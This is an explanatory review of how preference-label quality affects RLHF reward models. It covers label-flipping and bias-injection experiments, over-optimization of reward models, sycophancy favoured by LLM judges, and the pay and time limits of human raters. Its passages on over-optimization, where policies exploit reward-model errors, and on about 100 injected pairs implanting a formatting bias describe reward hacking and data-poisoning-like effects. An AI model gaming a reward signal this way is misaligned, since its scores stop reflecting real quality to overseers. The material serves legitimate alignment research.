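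For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one to add more of that feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites and should differ in little else. Three people compared each pair. Most were crowd workers who had passed a test for AI rating work, but the researchers judged the vague answers themselves because those questions needed expert knowledge.

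Averaged over the five features, four public reward models and three commercial models acting as LLM judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models chose the longer version 60% of the time, against 34% for people, and the version with more jargon 48% of the time, against 21% for people. Both the reward models and people chose the structured version in about 90% of pairs. The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than the human raters, who chose it about half the time. The LLM judges chose it 75–85% of the time, so a developer who replaced raters with these judges would probably make sycophancy worse.

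The human verdicts were often close, which explains some of the models' disagreement with them. The published agreement figures imply that all three raters agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs and just over half of the vagueness pairs. Where the vote was two to one, three different raters could easily have reversed it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 examples from Skywork, the collection used to train all four reward models. When only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers suggest that reward models turn slight imbalances in the labels into strong preferences.

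Imbalance in the training labels explains only part of the pattern. The largest imbalance was for structure, where the reward models' preferences matched people's. Jargon fits the explanation better, since a small imbalance accompanied a large gap between models and people. For length and vagueness, the correlations with the training labels were close to those with the test raters' choices, so a simple imbalance doesn't explain why the models favored long and vague answers so much more than people did. The paper also describes the Skywork labels as human choices, but the collection includes OffsetBias, a dataset built to correct the biases of automatic evaluators, so the labels don't only record what raters liked.

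Their remedy, counterfactual data augmentation, adds examples in which only the rejected answer has the feature. They took training pairs where neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature, in some cases with a few hundred ordinary examples mixed in. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

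| Feature | How often reward models chose the version with more of it | How often they disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

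Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon clearly brought the models closer to people's preferences. For length, the models chose the longer version less often but disagreed with people almost as much as before, so they often still misjudged which long answers people liked. Training on the vagueness, jargon and length examples together gave similar results and lowered the score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, by about 0.9%.

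The new examples always train the reward model to penalize the feature. That is a poor correction for structure, which people liked, and for sycophancy, which the reward models already chose less often than people did. The researchers did not train a chatbot with the corrected reward models, so the effect on its answers is unknown.

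## Training experiments: how much bad labels change the model

Researchers can learn what raters favoured by studying existing labels, but they have to train models to learn how better labels would have changed a model. They alter some of the labels, train a model on the altered set, and compare it with one trained on the originals.

### Reversing labels at random

In a separate experiment from the one on choice blindness, Wu deliberately swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's public preference data. Wu made five versions of the training data, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs swapped at random, and left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. To average out chance differences between runs, Wu trained the smaller model five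 times on each version and the larger one three times.

The main measure was the reward gap, which is how much higher, on average, the reward model scored the chosen answer in a test pair than the rejected one. According to a curve Wu fitted to the results, the smaller model's gap halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%.

The second figure is less certain because it depends heavily on the shape of the curve between 30% and 50%, where Wu tested no rates. It is also higher than theory predicts. Under the Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data, randomly flipping 25% of labels should halve any gap.

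Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were already wrong. If the true figure was 12.5%, flipping 16.3% of all the labels at random would raise the share of wrong labels to only about 25%, because some flips would correct existing errors.

### What the accuracy figure misses

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the chosen answer the higher score. Wu's smaller model lost little accuracy until flips were very common:

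| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy, in points | Test pairs ranked differently from the model trained on the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Accuracy depends only on whether the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, not on the size of the gap. A pair scored 3 and 1 counts as correct, and so does the same pair scored 2.1 and 2. Flipping labels mostly shrank these gaps without reversing them. At a flip rate of 50%, the share of test pairs that the model got right with high confidence fell from 39% to almost none, but confident mistakes did not become more common.

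Changes in opposite directions also offset each other. At a flip rate of 10%, about 6% of test pairs went from right to wrong and 5% went from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed. Some of these changes would occur between any two training runs, so the flipped labels did not cause the full 11%. Errors in the test labels also make the measured loss in accuracy smaller than the true loss. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong at random, a true fall of 1.8 points would appear as 0.9.

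The reward gap can instead make a harmless change look serious. If flipped labels exactly halved every gap, the ranking of answers would stay the same, and a developer could train the same policy by halving the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Flipped labels do lasting harm when they distort some scores more than others. So neither measure shows how much worse the policy's answers would be.

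Large differences in reward model accuracy seem to matter. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, trained policies against four public reward models of about 7 billion parameters each. The reward models' accuracy on a mixed test set was 46%, 70%, 72% and 78%, and the policies' average scores rose in the same order. But on helpfulness prompts, the second most accurate reward model produced the best policy. The four reward models also differed in ways other than label quality.

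Wu mentions a scoring bug that distorted the ratings in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and was found only months later, when someone inspected the data by hand. The corrected ratings favoured a different answer in nearly half of the examples. Statistical tests in Wu's experiment could detect bad labels even when only 10% of labels were flipped, but they required several trained models or a reference model known to be clean, which developers rarely have.

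### From the reward model to the answers

Wu next tested whether reward models trained on flipped labels chose worse answers. A small language model generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from up to 64 of them, a method called best-of-N. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. With no flipped labels, best-of-N raised the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared when half were flipped.

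The result at 50% was inevitable, since labels reversed half the time contain no information about which answer is better. The judge in this test had also been trained on the original labels, including their mistakes. Wu points out that the scores from every damaged reward model rose as N grew, which a developer could mistake for progress. The rise was also inevitable, because the best of 64 answers can't score lower than the best of the first 32.

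Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, went further and trained policies. To know which labels were wrong, they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers from a 770-million-parameter model and added errors at rates from 5% to 50%. They trained the smaller model on these labels with DPO to summarise Reddit posts and to continue conversations from Anthropic's data. The win rate was the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the same model's answer before DPO.

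Below an error rate of 30%, each additional ten percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, ten more points of error lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a 45% error rate, with a win rate above 50%, but it did harm when the labels were completely random. Increasing the penalty for moving away from the reference model did not protect the policy from label errors, and sometimes made the results worse.

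The information lost to flipped labels helps explain why the damage grows slowly at first and quickly later. For pairs of responses with similar quality, a label with flip rate $e$ carries about $(1-2e)^2$ times as much information as a correct one. A set of 100,000 labels is then equivalent to about 64,000 correct labels when 10% are flipped, 16,000 at 30%, 4,000 at 40% and 1,000 at 45%. Gao and colleagues created four pairs for every prompt, for hundreds of thousands in total, so even at 45% they had the equivalent of several thousand correct labels. A developer with a smaller dataset would have too little information at a lower flip rate.

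### Mistakes on close pairs

Raters are more likely to make mistakes when two answers are close in quality. To see whether this matters, Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of training pairs with the smallest reward gaps or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly eliminated the average gap in both reward models, while reversing the clear pairs mostly preserved it. The smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the original model when the close pairs were reversed, and 23% when the clear pairs were.

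Wu attributes the result to close pairs supplying a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. This explanation is surprising because Bradley-Terry training updates the model most on labels to which it assigns low probability, such as reversed labels on clear pairs. The result needs to be replicated independently.

Gao and colleagues compared three types of labeling error and found that all three did about the same harm at the same overall error rate. The first type reversed labels at random. The second made mistakes more likely on close pairs, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The third added a random error to each answer's score, which also mostly affects close pairs.

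The two results may be compatible. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the simulated rater was right at least half the time on close pairs, so correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones overall. Wu reversed every close pair, which consistently trained the reward model in the wrong direction. Tired or hurried raters probably make random errors, like Gao's simulated rater. A shared bias towards longer responses is closer to Wu's experiment, because it reverses the correct label mainly when the two responses are close in quality.

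If errors do cluster on close pairs, leaving those pairs out should help. Gao and colleagues found that it did for their two clustered types of error, even though the filter removed over half of the data. The filter did not help against random flips. It also relied on the scores they had defined as true, whereas a developer would have to estimate those scores.

### Accuracy with 30–40% of labels flipped

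*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) is the source of an often-cited claim that reward models are robust to random label flips until 30–40% of labels are wrong. Its experiments used four public preference datasets and reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy.

Those percentages understate the loss, because guessing alone gives 50% accuracy. If a reward model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 95% of it would mean an accuracy of 66.5%. Keeping 79% would mean about 55%, a loss of nearly three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. The 79% came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the Anthropic data, which Wu also used.

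Shen and colleagues, like Wu, found that flipping labels pushed the predicted chance of the chosen answer winning towards 50%, which is why accuracy changed so little. This helped on one dataset, where the reward model had been overconfident. Its average error in predicting how often answers would win fell from 0.183 before the flips to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped.

Much of the robustness may come from these datasets having more labels than training needs. Shen and colleagues found that reward models trained on 10,000 examples, or a tenth of a dataset, often did as well on a general test as those trained on the whole. By the arithmetic above, flipping 30% of labels removes about as much information as discarding 84% of them, and such datasets could often lose that much without lowering the test score.

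### A hundred pairs that favour lists

Errors in the same direction can have a large effect even when there are far fewer of them. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every pair in which an answer contained bold type or a list from UltraFeedback data. They then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except for the format, and labelled the formatted version as better. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs for each format, again identical except for the format. An unbiased model would choose the formatted version about half the time.

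| Added pairs, as a share of the data | How often the model chose bold type | How often it chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% of it is at most about 100 pairs. That was enough to make the reward model choose lists more than 70% of the time.

The experiment made the bias unusually easy to learn. The researchers had removed every example that contradicted it, and each pair they added could teach the model only to prefer the format. In ordinary data, a rater's slight preference for lists competes with real differences in quality, and some good answers have no lists. The figures therefore do not show that 100 careless labels would ruin a normal dataset.

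Ordinary data can produce an equally strong bias. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback without removing formatted answers, it chose answers with bold type 89% of the time and answers with lists 92.5% of the time. GPT-4 supplied those labels, so they reflect an LLM judge's preferences more than those of human raters. A version of the reward model that learned a separate score for format brought both figures close to 50%, with little loss on a general test.

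### Over-optimization

The damage also depends on how hard a developer trains against the reward model. Every reward model scores some answers too high. Picking the higher-scoring of two answers mostly selects good ones, but the top scorer among a thousand is more likely to be an answer whose score is far too high. With enough training, the reward model's score can keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls, which is called over-optimization.

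According to Wu's summary, a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton on scaling laws for reward models showed that the reward model's score eventually diverges from the true reward. This over-optimization can happen even if nobody mislabelled anything, because the reward model learns from a limited number of examples.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which describes a system for simulating raters, suggests that inconsistent labels make overoptimization worse. It reports training a 7-billion-parameter model on labels from three sources: 16 crowd workers who had passed a screening test, a mixture of 13 LLM judges with 25% of their labels flipped at random, and GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt. As optimization continued, win rates rose and then fell with labels from the crowd workers and the noisy mixture, but did not fall with GPT-4's labels.

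GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three crowd workers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowd worker did (66%), but it was much more consistent with itself. The researchers therefore suspect that disagreement between raters and inconsistency within each rater cause part of the over-optimization. In a follow-up test, the fall was strongest when flipped labels were combined with a mixture of judges, and it also seemed to occur with flipped labels alone.

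However, the same kind of judge that labelled each policy's training data also evaluated the policy. If GPT-4 consistently overrates some feature when labelling, it will also count more of that feature as an improvement when judging. Consistent labels may therefore delay the fall in scores from the labeller without making the policy any better by other judges' standards.

The crowd workers' labels were inconsistent but still useful. In human comparisons, RLHF on these labels raised the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 44% to 55%. Longer answers may account for some of the gain, since the crowd workers preferred them and training made the model's answers longer.

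Further optimization strengthens a shared bias. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary DPO, which uses a fixed set of answers, with methods that repeatedly score the policy's newest answers. Policies trained with the repeated methods used more bold type and lists. After one round with 20,000 pairs, a policy trained by repeated DPO was about as biased as one trained by ordinary DPO on 60,000 pairs, and further rounds increased the bias.

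### Why the figures differ

In these experiments, taken at face value, the share of bad labels needed to cause noticeable trouble ranges from a fraction of 1% to more than 40%.

| Experiment | Largest model trained on the altered labels | Change to the labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | 2 billion parameters | 16.3% or 32.6% flipped, depending on the model | Average reward gap halved |
| Gao and colleagues | 770 million | Up to 30% wrong, with no common direction | Less than 10 points of win rate lost per 10 points of error |
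| Shen and colleagues | 7 billion | 30% flipped | 79–95% of best accuracy kept |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 billion | 0.7% added in favour of lists | Lists chosen 77.5% of the time, up from 51% |

The last row differs from the others mostly because of the direction of the errors. Flipping 30% of 70,000 labels makes 21,000 changes with no common direction, whereas the added pairs, at most about 500, all favoured lists. Gao and colleagues' finding that the type of error makes no difference applies only to errors without a common direction, because none of the three types they tested had one.

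The first and third rows differ mainly in what they measure. Flipped labels shrink the reward gap long before they reverse many rankings, so the same training run can look badly damaged by one study's measure and robust by the other's.

Model size does not have a consistent effect on how well reward models tolerate flipped labels. Wu's larger reward model tolerated about twice as many flips as the smaller one. But in tests by Shen and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model kept 79% of its best accuracy on the Anthropic data, while a 350-million-parameter model kept 89%. A second 7-billion-parameter model, already trained for chat, kept 93%. Wu notes that commercial reward models typically have from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. They might resist flips better, or they might learn subtler shortcuts that hide the damage.

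Random flips remain a common test because they are easy to create and control. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (July 2026) still produced its noisy data by swapping answers with a fixed probability. A method that passes such a test may not protect against a bias that raters share.

### Labels from different groups of raters

Another approach varies who supplies the labels without altering the labels themselves. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated answers to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness and other qualities. The researchers then trained seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at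 a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared.

Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. These gaps are smaller than the 24-point fall in toxicity from training on everyone's toxicity ratings.

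Black participants rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so the models learned different standards. The differences in the models' scores are therefore not evidence that any group made more mistakes. GPT-4o-mini assigned the scores, and if its ratings of emotional awareness are closer to those of liberal or White participants, models trained on those participants' ratings will score higher without being better for everyone. Raters within each group also disagreed a good deal.

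How Ali and colleagues handled disagreement made a larger difference than which group they chose. Toxicity fell by 24 points when they kept every rating, 23 when they averaged the ratings for each answer, 16 when they used a majority vote, and only 4 when they kept just the answers on which all raters agreed. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information. However, the 4-point drop may be small simply because raters disagreed on 85% of answers, and discarding those left very little to train on.

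*Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (2024) tested label sources on a task with clearer right answers than rating preferences. The researchers trained a small language model to find the uses for a product that customers mentioned in reviews, training it separately on labels from experts, two commercial vendors, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both vendors' labels produced significantly worse models than labels from the experts, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

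The vendors' workers found uses in 24% and 18% of reviews, while experts found them in about 30%, so the workers seem to have missed many. Because the vendors' labels tended to miss uses, a model trained on them could learn to miss them too. However, the task was not a choice between two answers, and expertise may matter less when raters judge tone or style.

### Correcting real labels

Artificial flips may not resemble the mistakes that raters make, so some researchers try to correct existing labels instead. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed every label that a trained model scored as wrong, which was 25% of the labels in the Anthropic data and 20% in a set of summaries. It then trained one policy on the original labels and another on the changed ones. Both policies improved on the starting model, but the one trained on the changed labels improved more on both datasets.

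*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a similar benefit for reward models. The 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made the reward model noticeably less accurate, and reversing the labels that appeared wrong improved it.

In both cases a model classified labels as mistakes. It may have reversed some labels from raters with unusual but reasonable preferences, and an evaluation that favors the same responses as the model would show this as an improvement. The gain in *RLTHF* means that the reversals probably corrected more labels than they spoiled, not that 25% of the Anthropic labels were wrong. If 60% of the reversals were right, they would have corrected 15% of the dataset and spoiled 10%, for a net improvement of five percentage points.

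## Who rates AI answers, for what pay and under what limits

Human preference labels come from paid workers, who often work under time limits. Developers publish little about their working conditions, so most of the evidence comes from unions, campaign groups and journalists.

Reports often use the term "data worker" for three different jobs. Some workers produce preference labels by comparing or scoring a model's answers. Others read harmful text or watch harmful videos and sort them into categories, so that a filter can learn to block similar material. A third group outlines objects in photographs for systems such as self-driving cars. The same vendor may sell all three services, but the wage for outlining objects is poor evidence of what a rater of chatbot answers earns.

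### The 2025 survey of US data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025, is the closest thing to a survey of US raters. It was produced by the campaign group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), a branch of the Communications Workers of America for people who work for Google's parent company or its contractors. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 US data workers, found through social media and worker networks, and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. They included search quality raters, LLM evaluators, content writers and internet safety evaluators, so this survey mixes jobs too. It breaks down pay by type of employment, not by job.

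Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. The median wage was $14.60 for part-time employees, the largest group, $21 for full-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors, though only 21 contractors gave a figure. Contractors have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime pay. AWU-CWA and TechEquity use the overall medians to estimate annual earnings of $22,620, assuming 52 weeks of work. More than half of the respondents also had another job.

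The hourly wage leaves out unpaid time. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received pay for time when no tasks were available. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay makes about $11.75 an hour overall. Of the 22 respondents who had calculated their effective rate, 73% believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

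A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. About 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and 22% had been homeless because they could not afford housing. It is unclear from the survey report whether they were doing data work while homeless. Vermes nevertheless attributes the homelessness to their wages in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, a headline that extends a finding about roughly 35 people to a whole industry.

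Respondents also described how employers trained and assessed them:

| Condition | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Standards for staying in good standing were somewhat or very unclear | 86% |
| Qualifying tests were unpaid | 53% |
| Tasks they had not been adequately trained for arrived several times a week or more | 46% |
| Training was not effective | 36% |
| The employer or platform had suspended them at some point | 31% |
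| Training was unpaid | 26% |

The survey's summary gives a higher figure, 87%, for respondents who "regularly" received tasks they weren't trained for. That seems to count everyone who did not answer "never", including people who received such tasks about once a month. A few other totals don't match either. For example, contractors make up 19% of respondents in one place and 23% in another. These differences are too small to change the overall findings.

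The interviews give some idea of what unclear standards mean in practice. One GlobalLogic worker had to reach 97% accuracy using written guides that did not cover many of the answers she had to rate. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down his response. Managers often told workers to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing. (Outlier is a platform owned by Scale AI.)

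Many respondents still wanted to keep their jobs if the pay and conditions improved. They valued working from home, setting their own hours and taking breaks as needed. This flexibility mattered especially to people with caring duties or poor health, and 34% of respondents reported a disability. Some had made friends through the work or took pride in it. One rater enjoyed learning to judge a model's answers for accuracy and tone, until her employer changed her tasks without warning. Asked which benefits they would like, 63% chose paid wellness time and 51% chose better health insurance.

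### Minutes per task

Vendors often set an average estimated time for a task. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of respondents had to meet such times, and more than half of those said the times were often too short to complete the task accurately. A third said they skipped tasks or passed them on every week for this reason.

The estimated time for a task can act as a target, a cap on pay or a deadline. A worker who checked facts for Google projects through the subcontractor Digitive had five minutes per task and knew that her employer monitored her speed. Another Digitive worker recalled a manager warning raters to work faster or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet won the project.

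A Telus worker said that pay stopped at a task's estimated time, so ten minutes spent on a five-minute task earned five minutes' pay. The worker's example was checking a YouTube video for violations, which is content moderation, but a former Outlier worker described similar limits for grading text. The Outlier worker sometimes had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task that passed its maximum time expired and paid nothing. On another, workers had two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving and earned nothing if they failed.

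A 2023 Bloomberg investigation, summarised in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, reported that people rating Google's chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes per task. That could be enough for a short answer about a familiar subject, but far too little for a long one with several sources to check. Most of these accounts of short limits don't give the length of a typical task, so it is hard to judge how severe the limits were.

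Some raters also had to judge answers on subjects they did not know. Android Authority, citing TechCrunch, reports that GlobalLogic used to instruct Gemini raters to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or maths. In late 2024 Google changed the policy and encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, said in a filmed interview that his instructions were to ask Gemini about anything he didn't know instead of spending an hour on research. If other raters followed the same instruction, some ratings of Google's models would partly reflect Gemini's own output.

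### Harmful text and images

The best-known pay figure in this field, less than $2 per hour, was for labelling harmful text, not for comparing a chatbot's answers. It comes from *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), which reports on about three dozen people in Kenya who worked for OpenAI through the outsourcing firm Sama. From November 2021 they sorted descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Their labels trained a detector for such text, which OpenAI later built into ChatGPT.

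Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of company documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Three employees said the company expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Some passages were over 1,000 words. All four interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally.

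Sama disputed several of these figures. It said workers had to label 70 passages per shift, which would allow nearly eight minutes each, and could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax. It said the $12.50 also covered premises, benefits, quality checks and team leaders. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early, and announced in January 2023 that it would stop all work with sensitive content.

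Content moderation can involve tighter limits. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, describes research she did in 2023 and 2024 with Brazilian workers who fact-checked posts for Meta through the vendor Appen. They had to assess 40 posts an hour and received about $3.50 for each hour they completed successfully. Meta and Appen declined to answer her questions.

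Image labelling seems to include some of the lowest-paid work. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an October AFP report carried by Dawn, states that Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, paid about one US cent for tasks that could take hours. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage in every country where it operates, which cannot be true of those tasks if they paid as little as reported.

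### Experts and general workers in 2026

As models improve, developers need more people who can judge specialised answers, and some of them earn far more than general workers. According to Dawn, Outlier was advertising $30 to $50 an hour in October 2025 for experts in fields such as biology and for people who could work in Malay. In an article published by Mint in August 2026, a researcher who had interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia reported that specialists in richer countries could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, though such tasks were rare. Most of the interviewees did general work such as drawing boxes around objects or annotating audio, and normally earned A$6 a day or less.

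Advertised rates for experts also vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that platforms advertise. On 4 December 2026, the medians for jobs in law, medicine and finance open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. The category can include both surgeons and bookkeepers, so the gap partly reflects different jobs. Advertised rates also do not show how many hours of work a person will get.

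Well-paid projects may last only a few days. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) describes Katya, a writer who lost her content marketing work to AI and joined Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data. She and several hundred others wrote sample chatbot questions, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good, but the project stopped two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. Another Mercor worker, a philosopher whom Vermes calls Jen, took a job at $55 an hour that ended after two weeks.

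Katya's first project also shows how expert work can differ from choosing between two answers. A set of criteria defines a good answer in advance, and a developer can apply it to many later answers, so a mistake in the criteria could affect more training examples than one wrong preference label. In her next project, which was closer to ordinary rating, she judged conversations between a chatbot and real users for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions.

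A communications expert using the name Victoria evaluated AI outputs for a leading laboratory through a recruitment platform, according to an account published by the Turkish news site bianet on 4 October 2026. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she was not paid for tasks that ran over. The number of people on the project also tripled, so new tasks disappeared within seconds. Her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks.

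This is one anonymous person's account, and it doesn't include the old and new time limits. But a high hourly rate combined with unpaid waiting and overruns means some experts face pressures similar to those on general raters. bianet adds that other people do well on these platforms, which offer flexible and often well-paid work in a difficult job market.

### Vendors and their clients

Vendors set the pay and the rules, but their largest clients have considerable influence over both. In March 2026, Silva mapped these relationships for SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that investigates multinational companies. She found in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 vendors between them. Amazon uses 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The list is probably incomplete because Silva relied on public sources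 such as company publications, media reports and union statements. She did not survey workers.

A single client can supply 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue, and can usually turn to other vendors. Google, for instance, accounted for about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024. A year earlier, Appen's US raters had won a pay rise from roughly $10–13 an hour to $14 or $14.50, according to Michigan Public's *Google's ghost workers are demanding to be seen by the tech giant* (2023). Google said it ended the contract to improve efficiency, and the timing alone doesn't prove the pay rise was the reason.

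Workers can lose their jobs quickly when a client leaves. In April 2026, Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended its contract there, according to *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026). One of the workers had earned about $230 a month before tax on projects that included Meta's camera glasses. Neither Meta nor Sama responded to Arends before publication.

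Silva used outside assessments of working conditions from Fairwork, a research project that scores platforms by surveying and interviewing workers and interviewing managers. Fairwork had assessed four of the 30 vendors. All four scored below 5 out of 10, only two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage.

In reply to Silva, Appen said it had since introduced rates that pay everyone at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI called Fairwork's evaluation "overly subjective in key areas". It said its contractors choose when and how much to work, and that it has safeguards to keep their earnings at or above the local minimum. Amazon pointed to its supply chain standards, which require suppliers to provide safe conditions and treat workers with respect.

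Some of these disputes have reached US courts. In documents seen by AFP, workers accuse Scale AI of failing to pay them, treating employees as contractors and exposing them to traumatic content. Scale AI declined to discuss open cases, but said it warns workers about sensitive topics and lets them stop a task at any time. bianet reports that in April 2026 the company agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included misclassification and unpaid waiting time, though a settlement does not establish whether the claims were true.

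### Who took part in the surveys and interviews

AWU-CWA and TechEquity did not survey a random sample, so the margin of error for a random sample of 160 people, about eight percentage points, does not apply to their results. People with complaints may be more likely to answer a survey that a union shares. The union also uses the results to campaign. In the press release *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), the Alphabet Workers Union's president called on data workers to join the union's fight. Journalists also tend to look for people with a story to tell, which may leave out workers whose projects ran smoothly.

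The available samples may also leave out some people with serious complaints. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), for which the German development agency GIZ consulted people in Asia and Africa, found that confidentiality agreements routinely stop data workers from reporting harm. The samples could therefore make conditions look worse or better than they are.

Other researchers have recruited more widely. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a European team that posted its survey as a paid task on several platforms and received more than 5,000 responses. This method can reach people with no link to a union or a reporter. But the survey covered general online tasks, so it can't show what raters of AI answers earn or how long they have for each one. Vendors' records of pay and time per task could show both.

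The accounts of time pressure are still credible evidence that some raters work this way, because they come from workers at several vendors and from both the union and the press. Independent reporting also supports some of the wider complaints. Half a dozen people who had worked at GlobalLogic told The Christian Science Monitor in June 2024 that they had not been treated as respected professionals. But none of these investigations compared the workers' ratings with a correct answer or with ratings made under better conditions, so they don't show whether being paid for only three minutes makes a rater less likely to pick the better answer.

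## Whether pay, time limits and strain change the labels

To find out whether poor conditions make raters' labels worse, researchers have to vary the conditions and compare the labels. They have often done this with pay, though mostly on simpler tasks than judging a chatbot's answers. There is much less evidence on time limits, tiredness and distress.

### The level of pay

In a 2009 experiment, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid workers on Mechanical Turk different rates to sort traffic-camera pictures into time order. Better-paid workers did more sorting but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than those paid less.

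Later trials had similar results. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) summarises research in which higher fixed payments did not consistently improve labels and the effect of pay depended on the task.

One reason may be that a higher rate per item rewards speed as well as care. Suppose a rater earns $1 per comparison and needs four minutes to do it carefully or two minutes to do it badly. She makes $15 an hour if she is careful and $30 if she isn't. Doubling the rate raises what she gains by hurrying from $15 an hour to $30. She also has more to lose if her employer dismisses her for poor work, but that matters only if the employer checks. Otherwise the higher rate mainly gives her a reason to do more comparisons.

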